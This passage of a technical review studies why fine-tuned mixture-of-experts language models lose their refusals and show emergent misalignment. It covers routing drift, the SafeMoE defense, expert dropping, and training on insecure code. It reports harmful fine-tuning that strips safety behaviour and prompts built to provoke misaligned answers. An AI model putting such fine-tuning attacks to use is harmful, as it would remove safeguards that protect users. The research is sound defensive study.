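The evidence for the first two steps comes from models that had not been fine-tuned further. *SAFEx* (2025) reports that several MoE models rely heavily on a small set of "safety-critical" experts to refuse, and that masking those experts made the models refuse much less. In *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment* (2025), Kim, Song and colleagues added the last two steps and built a defense on them called SafeMoE.

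### Routing drift on harmful requests

Kim and colleagues measured routing drift with the KL divergence $D_t$ defined earlier, from the original, safety-trained model to the fine-tuned one. They computed it at the last token of each of the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Their harmfulness score is the percentage of the model's answers to those requests that Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, labels unsafe.

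OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite were fine-tuned on a benign set and a harmful set. The benign set had 5,500 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. The harmful set mixed 5,000 dialogue summaries from SAMSum with 500 harmful examples from BeaverTails. Drift and harmfulness rose together during training on either set, with a strong correlation, and the harmful set produced more of both.

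These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because they come from checkpoints of the same training runs. Almost anything that grows steadily during training, such as the size of the adapter's weights, would also correlate with harmfulness. Successive checkpoints are also not independent, so the very small p-values overstate the strength of the evidence.

### A penalty on routing drift

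SafeMoE tries to keep the original routing on harmful requests while the model learns its new task. Before training, it records the original router's raw scores $r^{(\ell)}(x)$ in each of the $L$ MoE layers for a set $D_h$ of 100 harmful requests. The penalty compares them with the current scores $r'^{(\ell)}(x)$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reg}}=\frac{1}{|D_h|\,L}\sum_{x\in D_h}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\mathrm{softmax}\frac{r^{(\ell)}(x)}{\tau}\,\Big\|\,\mathrm{softmax}\frac{r'^{(\ell)}(x)}{\tau}\right)$$

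The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the penalty concentrates on the top-ranked experts. By default, training pauses once per epoch to reduce the penalty on all 100 requests, so a three-epoch run makes only three passes over them. These passes added about 2% to the training time. The penalty uses only router scores, not examples of refusals.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness before | After fine-tuning | With the penalty |
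|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | Summaries and harmful examples | 0 | 62.0 | 5.0 |
| OLMoE | SQL and harmful examples | 0 | 64.0 | 17.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | Summaries and harmful examples | 3.0 | 49.0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Summaries and harmful examples | 0 | 70.0 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Harmful examples only | 1.0 | 67.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Harmful examples only | 2.0 | 84.0 | 7.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Harmful examples only | 7.0 | 79.0 | 3.0 |
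| Mixtral 8x22B | Harmful examples only | 7.0 | 78.0 | 8.0 |

The penalty reduced task performance only slightly. OLMoE scored 48.9 on summarization with it and 49.3 without it. The penalty also worked on a second set of harmful requests, HEx-PHI, where it cut OLMoE's harmfulness from 79.7 to 6.3.

SafeMoE therefore works well as a defense in these tests. But it could work without the four-step explanation being right.

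### What the penalty actually trains

In the experiments in the table, Kim and colleagues trained rank-8 LoRA adapters on attention projections only. For OLMoE, they trained about 1.0 million adapter weights, on just the query and value projections. The router and all the experts stayed frozen.

The routing drifted only because attention changed the hidden states that the router reads. Li and colleagues found the same effect when they suppressed an attention head in their factual-recall experiment. The experts that supposedly support refusal still had their original weights. This leaves two explanations for the loss of refusal. The changed hidden states may have sent harmful requests to the wrong experts, or they may have weakened refusal directly and shifted the routing as a side effect.

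The penalty's success doesn't settle this, because the penalty also acts on attention. With the router frozen, training can reduce the penalty only by changing the attention adapters. If fine-tuning shifts a hidden state by $\delta$, the penalty is zero only if $\delta\cdot e_i$, the change in expert $i$'s raw score, is the same for every expert. In each layer of OLMoE, that puts 63 constraints on a 2,048-dimensional hidden state.

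Those 63 directions probably matter for refusal even if the choice of experts doesn't. If the router scores harmful and harmless requests differently, as in the first step of the explanation, their hidden states must differ along the directions that determine those scores. A penalty that preserves the router's scores also preserves that part of the difference, and later layers can use it regardless of which experts run.

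Kim and colleagues' further experiments mostly fit both explanations:

- Drift was largest in OLMoE's upper layers, and penalizing only layers 8–15 protected the model about as well as penalizing all 16 layers. Penalizing lower layers alone did much less. However, a penalty on an upper router also constrains the attention adapters in all the layers below it, while a penalty on a lower router can't reach the adapters above it.
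- Lower temperatures gave more protection, which Kim and colleagues attribute to a sharper focus on safety-critical experts. A lower temperature also makes the whole penalty stronger. For small changes, the penalty is roughly the variance of the score changes divided by $2\tau^2$, so halving $\tau$ would quadruple it if the variance stayed the same.
- With full fine-tuning of OLMoE, the penalty cut harmfulness from 58.0 to 2.0. Kim and colleagues consider this confirmation that routing is central, because the experts had also trained on harmful data. But the penalty's gradient reaches the experts too, in every layer except the last, since their outputs feed the later routers.

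A model can apparently recover most of its refusals while much of the routing drift remains, which counts against the routing explanation. SafeDelta, a defense that chooses which weight changes to keep after fine-tuning, lowered OLMoE's harmfulness from 62.0 to 13.0 without targeting the router. Kim and colleagues found that substantial routing drift remained in the upper layers under SafeDelta and the other rival defenses.

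### Dense models lose refusal too

Dense models, which have no experts to choose from, also stop refusing after fine-tuning. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fully fine-tuned two dense models on 100 benign Alpaca examples. The rate of unsafe answers on HEx-PHI rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. The "routing" in the title is a metaphor for how a model turns its internal representation of a harmful request into a refusal.

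They also copied hidden states from a safety-trained Llama model into its fine-tuned version, at the position where the answer begins. Copying the final layer's state restored 96.9% of the refusal margin, which is the gap between the scores of typical refusal words and compliant ones. This is weak evidence that the final layer caused the loss of refusal. Only a normalization step and the output matrix come after that state, so copying it was almost certain to restore the next-word scores.

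Their repair experiments are more directly relevant to SafeMoE. After the 100-example fine-tune, training on ten safety examples reduced unsafe answers to 0%. A little training on harmful requests can therefore restore refusal with no router involved, although those examples included refusals, which SafeMoE's penalty does not.

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, compared dense and MoE models directly. They trained rank-16 attention adapters on 1,600 benign examples, using five datasets and three seeds for each model. For every original model they fitted linear probes, which are simple classifiers that separate harmful from harmless requests using the hidden state. They then applied the same probes, unchanged, to the fine-tuned models. To measure how well a probe still worked, they divided the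 gap between its mean scores on the two kinds of request by the spread of the scores:

$$d'=\frac{\mu_{\mathrm{harmful}}-\mu_{\mathrm{harmless}}}{s},\qquad \text{retention}=\frac{d'_{\mathrm{tuned}}}{d'_{\mathrm{original}}}$$

At the last token of the request, retention stayed close to 1 in every model, so the hidden state still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. The separation shrank at the last token of the chat template, just before the model begins its answer. It shrank much more in the fine-tunes that weakened refusal, meaning they raised compliance with harmful requests by at least 10 percentage points.

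| Model | Type | Harmful compliance before | After, where refusal weakened | Retention where refusal weakened | Retention where it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Dense | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 0.44–0.53 | 0.62–0.89 |
| Qwen3-14B | Dense | 1.4% | 13.2–35.8% | 0.35–0.49 | 0.51–0.85 |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.57–0.76 | 0.88–0.99 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MoE | 0.7% | 11.1–21.9% | 0.41–0.50 | 0.78–0.91 |

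The MoE model behaved like the dense ones. This supports the idea that attention training changes the hidden state in a way that weakens refusal, whether or not the model has experts, but doesn't prove it, since Cao and colleagues did not test whether the change causes the compliance. Other information also fades at the template's last token, where a probe for the length of the request lost separation, though this loss of separation tracked refusal less closely.

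In these results, where refusal weakened, the hidden state at the request's last token moved by about half the original distance between harmful and harmless requests, but the probe could still distinguish the two. A router could therefore send that token to different experts even though the model still represents the request as harmful. An investigator should measure routing drift at both positions.

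### Removing experts without changing weights

There is also evidence that the experts themselves matter. Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeStart*, studied a common way to speed up MoE models: running fewer experts per token than the model was trained to use. They kept about two-thirds of the selected experts, dropped the lowest-ranked, and left the weights unchanged. When the prompt also told the model not to refuse, harmful answers rose by 18.4 percentage points in Qwen1.5-MoE, 9.5 in OLMoE and 6.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Among the other four models in the main comparison, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Moonlight gave fewer harmful answers, and the other two showed no significant change.

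Changing which experts run can weaken refusal in some models. But the top-ranked experts were still running when this happened, which fits poorly with the idea that refusal depends on a few special experts. In all three affected models, the router doesn't rescale the gate weights to sum to one, so dropping experts also lowers the total weight on the expert outputs. Lowering the total weight without dropping any experts increased harmful answers in all three models. Dropping experts while restoring the total weight increased them only in Qwen1.5-MoE.

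Much of the effect also passed through the hidden state. Dropping experts moved the state at the last prompt token toward the harmless side of the "refusal direction", which is the average difference between the states for harmful and harmless prompts. When Potraghloo and colleagues restored the state's original position along that direction, they removed 97% of the increase that arose at the first generated token in Qwen1.5-MoE, and 71% in OLMoE. Moving the state along random directions did not have this effect. So the choice of experts, the total expert weight and attention could all weaken refusal by changing the same part of the hidden state.

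### The swap that would separate the explanations

Swapping weights can't distinguish between the two explanations when only attention was fine-tuned. The original and tuned models have identical experts and routers, so exchanging those parts changes nothing. Removing the attention adapter restores the original model, which both explanations predict.

The useful test is the routing replay described earlier, run in both directions on harmful requests.

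| Test | If changed routing causes the loss | If changed hidden states cause it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model with the original routing | Refusals return | Refusals stay low |
| Original model with the tuned routing | Refusals fall | Refusals stay high |

The expert-weight term in the earlier formula for changes in a layer's output is zero here. Replay removes the routing term and leaves the input term. A partial result in both rows would mean both explanations contribute.

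The replay has to cover the tokens that determine whether the model refuses. When Potraghloo and colleagues ran all the experts on the prompt and first generated token, then fewer on later tokens, at most 0.9 points of the increase in harmful answers remained on their main test set. A replay should therefore include the chat template and at least the first few generated tokens. It also needs the routing controls and coherence score described earlier.

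Two further tests would show how SafeMoE's penalty protects refusal. One is to force a model trained with the penalty to use the routes of a model trained without it. If it still refuses, the penalty protected refusal mainly through the hidden state. The other is to train with the same penalty but replace the router's 64 vectors with random vectors of the same length. If this protects refusal equally well, the penalty doesn't need to preserve expert selection in particular.

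Kim and colleagues do not report any of these tests. The closest published result is Aleksandrov and colleagues' replay, in which most of the drift was a by-product. But they studied comment labeling, where router-only training also worked, so their result may or may not hold for refusal. For attention-only fine-tunes, the hidden state's direct effect seems more likely than routing to explain most of the loss, because the same training weakens refusal in dense models. Routing may add to the loss in models that are sensitive to which experts run.

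### Refusal beyond the preferred experts

Refusal may depend on shared experts, which routing drift can't bypass, as well as on a few routed experts. In *SEAL*, Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) searched four models with shared experts for harm-sensitive neurons, whose activity differs unusually strongly between harmful and harmless prompts. The proportion of neurons that were harm-sensitive was 63% to 89% as high in shared experts as in routed ones.

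A neuron that responds to harmful text doesn't necessarily help the model refuse. But when Meng and colleagues trained only the shared experts to prefer safe answers, the rate of harmful answers fell from 61.3% to 8.5% in DeepSeekMoE and from 20.7% to 2.4% in GLM-4.7-Flash. Shared experts can therefore support refusal, although they may have contributed little to it before this training. The training gave limited protection against later harmful fine-tuning of the whole model, after which DeepSeekMoE still gave harmful answers to 86.5% of requests, compared with 94.1% without the safety training.

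In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) found that selecting experts by routing statistics did not reliably locate the refusal signal.

Similar problems appear outside safety. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether four common statistics, including how often the router uses an expert, predict how much the model needs that expert. At each of 200 token positions per test, they removed the active expert that ranked highest on a statistic, then the one that ranked lowest, and compared the increases in prediction error. In three MoE models, none of the four statistics reliably identified the more important expert, so how often the router uses an expert is poor evidence of its importance. The test used ordinary Wikipedia text and removed one expert at one token, so it doesn't rule out that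 a group of experts matters for refusal.

Redundancy among experts may be part of the reason. In OLMoE, removing seven of the eight active experts at a single token barely changed the average prediction error in the layers tested from the first through the tenth. The last layer was much more sensitive. Damage to upper layers could therefore matter more for refusal, while the choice between two particular experts in a lower layer may hardly matter.

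Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, tested whether groups of experts each serve one purpose. In Command A+, which has 218 billion weights, they chose six groups from routing data before running any interventions. A group counted as a module if masking it hurt performance on its own subject more than masking random experts did, and hurt performance on every other subject at most a third as much. Only the Arabic group passed on independent text under the stricter statistical rule. Five of the six groups had real effects on their own subject, but those effects usually spread to other subjects or depended on the measurement.

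The researchers did not test a safety group. They also masked experts with the same numbers in every layer, so they could have missed modules made of different experts in different layers.

### How far "safety-critical expert" is a measured property

Researchers use the term "safety-critical expert" for different things. In their analysis of expert activation, Kim and colleagues apply it to the experts with the highest router probabilities on harmful instructions. This definition does not measure refusal. An expert with high router probabilities on all requests, or on the punctuation at the end of a request, could also qualify.

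The masking results in *SAFEx* are stronger because they measure an effect on refusal. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the experts selected for its safety repair were both necessary and sufficient for that repair. A set of experts can therefore be safety-critical in the sense that removing or retraining it measurably changes how often a particular model refuses particular requests.

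The claim that refusal is located in those experts is an interpretation. Removing them might shift the hidden state along the refusal direction, as dropping low-ranked experts did in Qwen1.5-MoE, even if they have no special role in refusing. No one has yet replayed the original routing to support the further claim that fine-tuned models refuse less because harmful requests no longer reach these experts. Until someone does, an investigator who finds routing drift on harmful requests should treat it as a sign that the hidden states have changed, and look first at the weights that the fine-tune trained.

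## Emergent misalignment in mixture-of-experts models

Fine-tuning can also make a model unsafe without weakening its refusals. After training on narrow harmful data, such as code with hidden security flaws, some models give hostile or dangerous answers to ordinary questions on other subjects. Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and it then gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time. Training on secure code did not have this effect.

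The usual test has eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would wish for, what it would do as ruler of the world, and how to make money quickly. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) uses a common version of the test, in which an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

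The rates depend a lot on which questions are asked and how the answers are scored. Betley and colleagues picked the eight questions after seeing which gave interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) repeated the original recipe on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a dense model, in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They got a rate of 6.6% counting only coherent answers, 4.8% counting all answers, and 4.0% when they also stopped counting answers written as code. A two-point gap between an MoE model and a dense one could therefore come from the scoring alone.

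Emergent misalignment is also distinct from the loss of refusal. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o on insecure code, 7.5% of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 0.2% after training on secure code. It still refused 98.1% of harmful requests, compared with 99.0% for the model trained on secure code.

### Evidence that MoE models resist it

*Emergent Misalignment in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, a 2025 workshop paper, reports less emergent misalignment in sparser models, which use a smaller share of their experts for each token. The researchers fine-tuned Mixtral-8x7B (2 of 8 experts per token, or 25%), GPT-OSS-20B (4 of 32, or 12.5%) and Qwen3-30B-A3B (8 of 128, or 6.25%) on insecure code and on unsafe medical advice. They suggest sparsity as a way to contain emergent misalignment.

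Three models are too few to establish an effect of sparsity. Even if sparsity had no effect, the three would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six. They also come from three different developers, so differences in training methods could be mistaken for an effect of sparsity.

The researchers also trained specific experts on the harmful data. This can show what those experts can learn, but not where in the model the behavior would end up after ordinary fine-tuning.

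In a small experiment in January 2026, two researchers found almost no emergent misalignment in Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B. They trained the model on 6,000 insecure-code examples, once with rank-32 LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. They then asked each checkpoint 24 questions, 50 times each, and at most 0.6% of any checkpoint's answers (7 of 1,200) were misaligned.

The researchers ran each kind of training only once, so the result doesn't show how much the rate varies between seeds. A language model judged only nine of the 35 checkpoints. For the others, the researchers searched for keywords and read some answers by hand, which could miss harmful answers that contain no suspicious words. Nemotron also has a shared expert and uses Mamba layers in place of most attention layers, so the low rate may have nothing to do with its routed experts.

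In *Thinking Hard, Going Misaligned*, Yan, Xu and He (2025) compared dense and MoE models directly. They trained models on ordinary math problems and then counted how often the models complied with the 300 harmful requests in HEx-PHI. Their results are therefore about refusal rather than emergent misalignment, the term used in the paper's title.

They fine-tuned four pairs of models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. As a control, they trained the same models on the stories from those problems, but with questions that need no math, such as "What did Natalia sell to her friends?" The table gives the change in harmful compliance in percentage points, with the dense model first in each pair.

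| Dense / MoE pair | After math | After control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B / OLMoE | +0.3 / −0.4 | −4.8 / −4.4 | 5.1 / 4.0 |
| Qwen3-4B / Qwen3-30B-A3B | +8.7 / −0.1 | −2.2 / −3.7 | 10.9 / 3.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini / Phi-3.5-MoE | +5.8 / 0.0 | −0.6 / −5.3 | 6.3 / 5.3 |
| Mistral-7B / Mixtral | +11.3 / +16.6 | +7.2 / +13.3 | 4.1 / 3.3 |

With the control subtracted, math training had a smaller effect on the MoE model in every pair, but in three of the pairs the gap was only about one percentage point, or three requests out of 300. Without the subtraction, Mixtral's safety fell more than Mistral's. The result also depended on the training data. When Yan and colleagues edited the math solutions to include careless shortcuts, compliance rose by an average of 16.77 points in the MoE models and 12.85 points in their counterparts.

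The MoE models also have many more total weights than the dense models they were compared with. Before fine-tuning and with written reasoning turned off, Qwen3-30B-A3B complied with 7.4% of the harmful requests and Qwen3-4B with 10.8%. The dense Qwen3-32B, which is about the same total size as the MoE model, complied with 7.6%. With reasoning turned on, however, the MoE model complied with fewer requests than Qwen3-32B, at 14.1% compared with 23.1%.

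### Sparse models that become misaligned

The best evidence against the sparsity claim comes from Schreiber and Goldstein, who fine-tuned 12 open models, seven of them MoE, on insecure code. They put rank-32 LoRA adapters on all the attention and feed-forward projections and trained each model for one epoch on 5,400 examples, usually with two seeds. Then they asked each model to complete 240 sentences three times each, such as "When my existence is threatened, I would".

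Another model scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. To separate the effect of insecure code from that of fine-tuning in general, Schreiber and Goldstein subtracted the score of the model trained on insecure code from the score of the same model trained on secure code. A positive number in the table means insecure code made the model more misaligned.

| Model | Experts used per token | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
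|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8 of 256 (3.1%), plus one shared | +3.06 | +4.42 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4 of 128 (3.1%) | +0.11 | +0.35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 8 of 128 (6.25%) | +1.02 | +1.21 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, instruct | 8 of 128 (6.25%) | +0.29 | +0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 of 32 (12.5%) | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Dense | +0.99 | +2.06 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Dense | +0.33 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Dense | −0.28 | +0.28 |

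Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B became significantly more misaligned with both seeds, and both are MoE models. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the largest effect, although it uses a smaller share of its experts than any model in the workshop paper. Sparsity can't explain why GPT-OSS-120B showed no significant effect, because it uses the same share of its routed experts as DeepSeek-V3.1. It also can't explain why only the larger of the two Qwen models became misaligned, because they use the same share as each other.

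Training on reckless medical advice made all 12 models significantly more misaligned, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and both GPT-OSS models. This is weaker evidence of emergent misalignment, because some test sentences are about human safety, which the medical data directly concerns. Schreiber and Goldstein therefore also used TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. After medical training, truthfulness fell in four of the seven MoE models and three of the five dense ones, a similar share of each type.

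Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the differences mainly to size. Across their 12 models and GPT-4o, misalignment after training on insecure code had a correlation of 0.67 with total size. They acknowledge that the two largest models or differences between families could explain this correlation. For an MoE model, size can mean either the total number of weights or the number used per token. DeepSeek-V3.1 has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion per token, fewer than Llama-3.1-70B. If size matters, it is probably total size rather than the number of weights used per token.

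### Other reasons the models might differ

Qwen3-30B-A3B's resistance to insecure code may simply be typical of Qwen3 models. The dense Qwen3-4B also showed no effect. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues, who found no emergent misalignment from insecure code in the dense Qwen3-32B. However, Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on harmful medical advice.

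Earlier safety training also differs between models. In Yan and colleagues' tests, Mixtral complied with 34.6% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, nearly five times the rate for Qwen3-30B-A3B. Mixtral might become misaligned more easily because it had less safety training, though the evidence is mixed. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models that started out better aligned lost more alignment after training on insecure code. But initial alignment did not predict the gap between insecure-code and secure-code training, their measure of emergent misalignment.

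The fine-tuning method can change the misalignment rate even within one model. Drake and Eberstadt trained the dense Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code. With rank-32 LoRA, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned, but with full fine-tuning only 0.3% were, about the same as in the Nemotron experiment. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced a rate of about 19%. So a low rate after full fine-tuning on insecure code is not evidence that an MoE architecture protects the model.

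The optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight updates, can have an even wider influence. Jason, Patrick Leask and Lev McKinney (2026) trained four sizes of Qwen3 with four optimizers, four harmful datasets and two batch sizes. Misalignment varied sevenfold across optimizers, and was lowest with Muon and highest with Lion. It still differed between optimizers among models with the same training loss.

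They attribute part of this to the shape of the LoRA update. Adam and Lion concentrated the update in a few directions, while Muon spread it almost evenly. When they trained with Adam, adding a penalty that spread the update more evenly eliminated emergent misalignment from insecure code. This explanation is incomplete because plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) produced the most concentrated updates, yet the same penalty made its results worse.

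Adapter placement might have a similar influence in an MoE model. Li and colleagues found that rank-1 updates inside experts changed a layer's output in more directions than a rank-256 branch beside the expert block did. Nobody seems to have tested whether this affects emergent misalignment.

Jason and colleagues also compared 12 models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 270 million to 235 billion weights. Above one billion weights, they found about the same misalignment rate, with no consistent effect of size or family. The largest model is presumably Qwen3-235B, an MoE model, since Qwen has no dense model of that size. If so, at least one MoE model was about as susceptible as the dense ones. That would agree with Schreiber and Goldstein's evidence that sparsity does not protect against misalignment, but the lack of a consistent size effect contradicts their finding that size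 matters. The two teams used different models and tests, so it is unclear which is right about size.

Finally, each expert in a sparser model trains on fewer tokens from the same dataset. If tokens are spread evenly across experts, an expert in Mixtral trains on four times as many as one in Qwen3-30B-A3B. If this is the only reason sparsity reduces misalignment, longer training might remove the protection.

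After the same number of training steps, emergent misalignment could have appeared in one model but not yet in another. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during training and looked for the last one without a significant effect. For DeepSeek-V3.1, this was step 8 of 40, when the model had already learned 93% to 100% of the insecure-coding task. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 with one seed, when the model had learned 97% of the task, and step 12 with the other, when it had learned 75%.

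The Nemotron result is some evidence against this explanation, because the LoRA run lasted about 750 steps without a lasting rise in misalignment. But the result doesn't show how well Nemotron had learned to write insecure code. A fair comparison would use models that had learned the task equally well.

### Whether experts could contain the change

Sparsity could plausibly limit emergent misalignment. If code tokens mostly use certain experts, training on insecure code should mainly change those experts, while questions about wishes or money would mostly use others.

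Research on how models represent features supports this argument to some extent. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026) explain emergent misalignment by the fact that models store features in overlapping directions. In simplified form, suppose training strengthens a target feature with unit direction $f_t$ by an amount $\epsilon$. A harmful feature with unit direction $f_h$ then changes by about

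$$\Delta a_h\approx\epsilon\,(f_t\cdot f_h)$$

If the directions of the target feature and a harmful feature have a cosine similarity of 0.3, strengthening the target strengthens the harmful feature 30% as much. Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, report that models using a smaller share of their experts have more features with a single meaning. Less overlap between features could reduce the accidental strengthening of harmful ones. But features can still overlap in MoE models, and Minegishi and colleagues tested their explanation on several models, including GPT-OSS-20B, which is an MoE model.

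The argument also leaves out attention. Schreiber and Goldstein's adapters changed attention as well as the experts, and an attention adapter acts on both code and questions about wishes. A trained shared expert would also act on both. In addition, both Zhou and colleagues and Lasy and colleagues found that routed experts are not cleanly separated by subject.

Yan and colleagues offer more direct evidence of separation. They found the 100 neurons most commonly active on math problems and the 100 most commonly active on harmful requests. The two sets shared no neurons in 83.3% of the layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, but shared some in every layer of Qwen3-4B.

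Much of this difference could be due to the MoE model having more neurons per layer. Each layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B has 98,304 routed neurons, while a layer of Qwen3-4B has 9,728. If Yan and colleagues picked 100 neurons per layer from all of these, two random sets would share an average of $100\times100/98{,}304\approx0.1$ neurons in the MoE model and about 1 in the dense one. About 90% of the MoE model's layers would have no overlap by chance, which is more than the 83.3% they observed. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that experts keep safety separate from reasoning. Yan and colleagues call for intervention experiments to test this.

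### When a low score is misleading

Qwen3-30B-A3B resists emergent misalignment from insecure code, but it doesn't resist unsafe fine-tuning in general. It lost much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests when Kim and colleagues trained it on harmful examples, and some of it when Cao and colleagues used benign data. Kim and colleagues' data contained examples of complying with harmful requests, whereas insecure code can cause emergent misalignment only if the model generalizes from code to unrelated subjects.

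A model can also score well on the usual test and still misbehave in other contexts. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.1 was trained on insecure code and then on up to about 43,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation. The extra training steadily reduced misalignment on the usual questions, but when a system prompt set up a coding context, some misalignment persisted even with the largest number of examples.

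Schreiber and Goldstein found something similar when they stopped training before misalignment appeared and then gave the models system prompts meant to provoke bad behavior. With three of these prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned completions 43% to 48% of the time, close to the 52% to 53% for the fully trained version and above the 21% to 27% for the secure-code version. With the "evil" prompt, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave them 45% of the time, closer to the rate for its secure-code version (36%) than for its fully trained one (74%).

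A test of a supposedly resistant MoE model should therefore include prompts that resemble the training data and compare the model with a version fine-tuned on secure code. Without that comparison, a developer could mistake the general effects of fine-tuning for emergent misalignment. Even after training on secure code, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned completions 22% of the time with no provoking prompt.

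### What dense models show about location

The most detailed evidence about where emergent misalignment sits comes from small dense models. Haseeb and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, producing three models. They then searched each one for the attention heads most involved in its misalignment:

1. They averaged the difference in hidden states between misaligned and aligned answers. This gave a "misalignment direction" in each layer.
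2. They copied the output of one head at a time from the tuned model into the base model. They measured how far this moved the hidden state in layer 23 toward that layer's direction.
3. They selected the five highest-scoring heads out of 368.
4. They generated answers from the tuned model with those five heads' outputs replaced by the base model's.

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Five selected heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
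|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Replacing the selected heads removed about 41% of the misalignment in the medical model and roughly three-quarters in the other two, without reducing coherence. Three of the five heads were the same in all three models. The samples were fairly small, with 144 answers per condition, and covered only nine prompts.

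This is good evidence that the heads' outputs matter, but it does not show that the change is in the attention weights. The adapters also modified the feed-forward blocks, which affects the inputs to later heads. Replacing a head's output with the base model's removes those effects along with any change in the head itself. Haseeb and Tahir ranked only attention heads, so their results don't show whether replacing feed-forward blocks would have worked as well or better.

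The heads also account for only part of the change in the hidden state. Copying all five heads into the base model closed about 22% of the gap along the misalignment direction for the medical model, 48% for the financial model and 52% for the sports model. The rest must have come from other heads, feed-forward blocks, or interactions between them.

Other researchers have looked for a common misalignment direction instead of particular components. Drake and Eberstadt describe work by Soligo and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B with rank-1 LoRA and extracted a direction from the fine-tuned model. Soligo's group used the direction to steer the original model and removed it from that fine-tune and two others of the same model. Removing it reduced misalignment across the fine-tunes, which suggests that different harmful datasets can affect the same part of the hidden state.

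Drake and Eberstadt tested how far such a direction transfers by taking one from a tuned Qwen2.5-32B model and adding it to another model that shared only its pretraining. This produced misaligned answers 2.83% of the time, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. Removing a model's own direction after training on openly harmful advice cut misalignment from 21% to 10%, so about half the misalignment did not depend on it. Steering away from the direction during training increased misalignment in some runs, so methods that block misalignment features during training need testing on each kind of data.

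Removing weights can also reduce emergent misalignment. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* reports this for Qwen2.5-14B, a dense model. For example, when a user was fed up with her husband, one fine-tuned model advised her to steal from him, but after pruning it suggested couples therapy.

### Why the location in an MoE model is still unknown

In an MoE model, a misalignment direction could come from attention, a shared expert, a few routed experts, or small contributions from many routed experts. The residual stream adds all these outputs together, so finding the direction there doesn't show which components produced it.

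Replacing attention heads would also be harder to interpret, because the router's input is the state after attention. If replacing five heads in Qwen3-30B-A3B reduced its misalignment, those heads might have been adding the misalignment direction themselves or causing the router to send tokens to experts that added it. Replaying the base model's routing would help distinguish these possibilities.

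The experiment needs an MoE model that becomes misaligned, so Qwen3-30B-A3B trained on insecure code is a poor choice. Qwen3-235B does become misaligned when trained on insecure code, but training it takes a lot of compute. An option that needs less compute is to train Qwen3-30B-A3B on bad medical advice and test it on questions unrelated to health or safety. If its answers to those questions are misaligned, swapping components could show whether the misalignment depends on attention, the experts, or both.

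Testing the sparsity claim requires a different experiment that compares models with the same data, total size and safety training but different numbers of experts per token. Researchers would need to run several seeds and compare the models at equal task performance, not just after equal numbers of steps. They could also train attention and expert adapters separately. If sparsity protects the model by confining the change to a few experts, that protection should be weaker when they train only the attention adapters.

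## Choosing where to edit safety behavior

A developer who finds the part of a model that causes an unwanted behavior can often restore that part's original weights. But this may also remove what the model was fine-tuned to do, and it can't fix a weakness that the original model already had. In those cases the developer needs a new edit, and the best place for it may not be the part that caused the problem. Meng and colleagues, for example, greatly reduced harmful answers by training only shared experts, which may not have caused those answers.

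| Target | What must be true for the edit to work | What else it touches |
|---|---|---|
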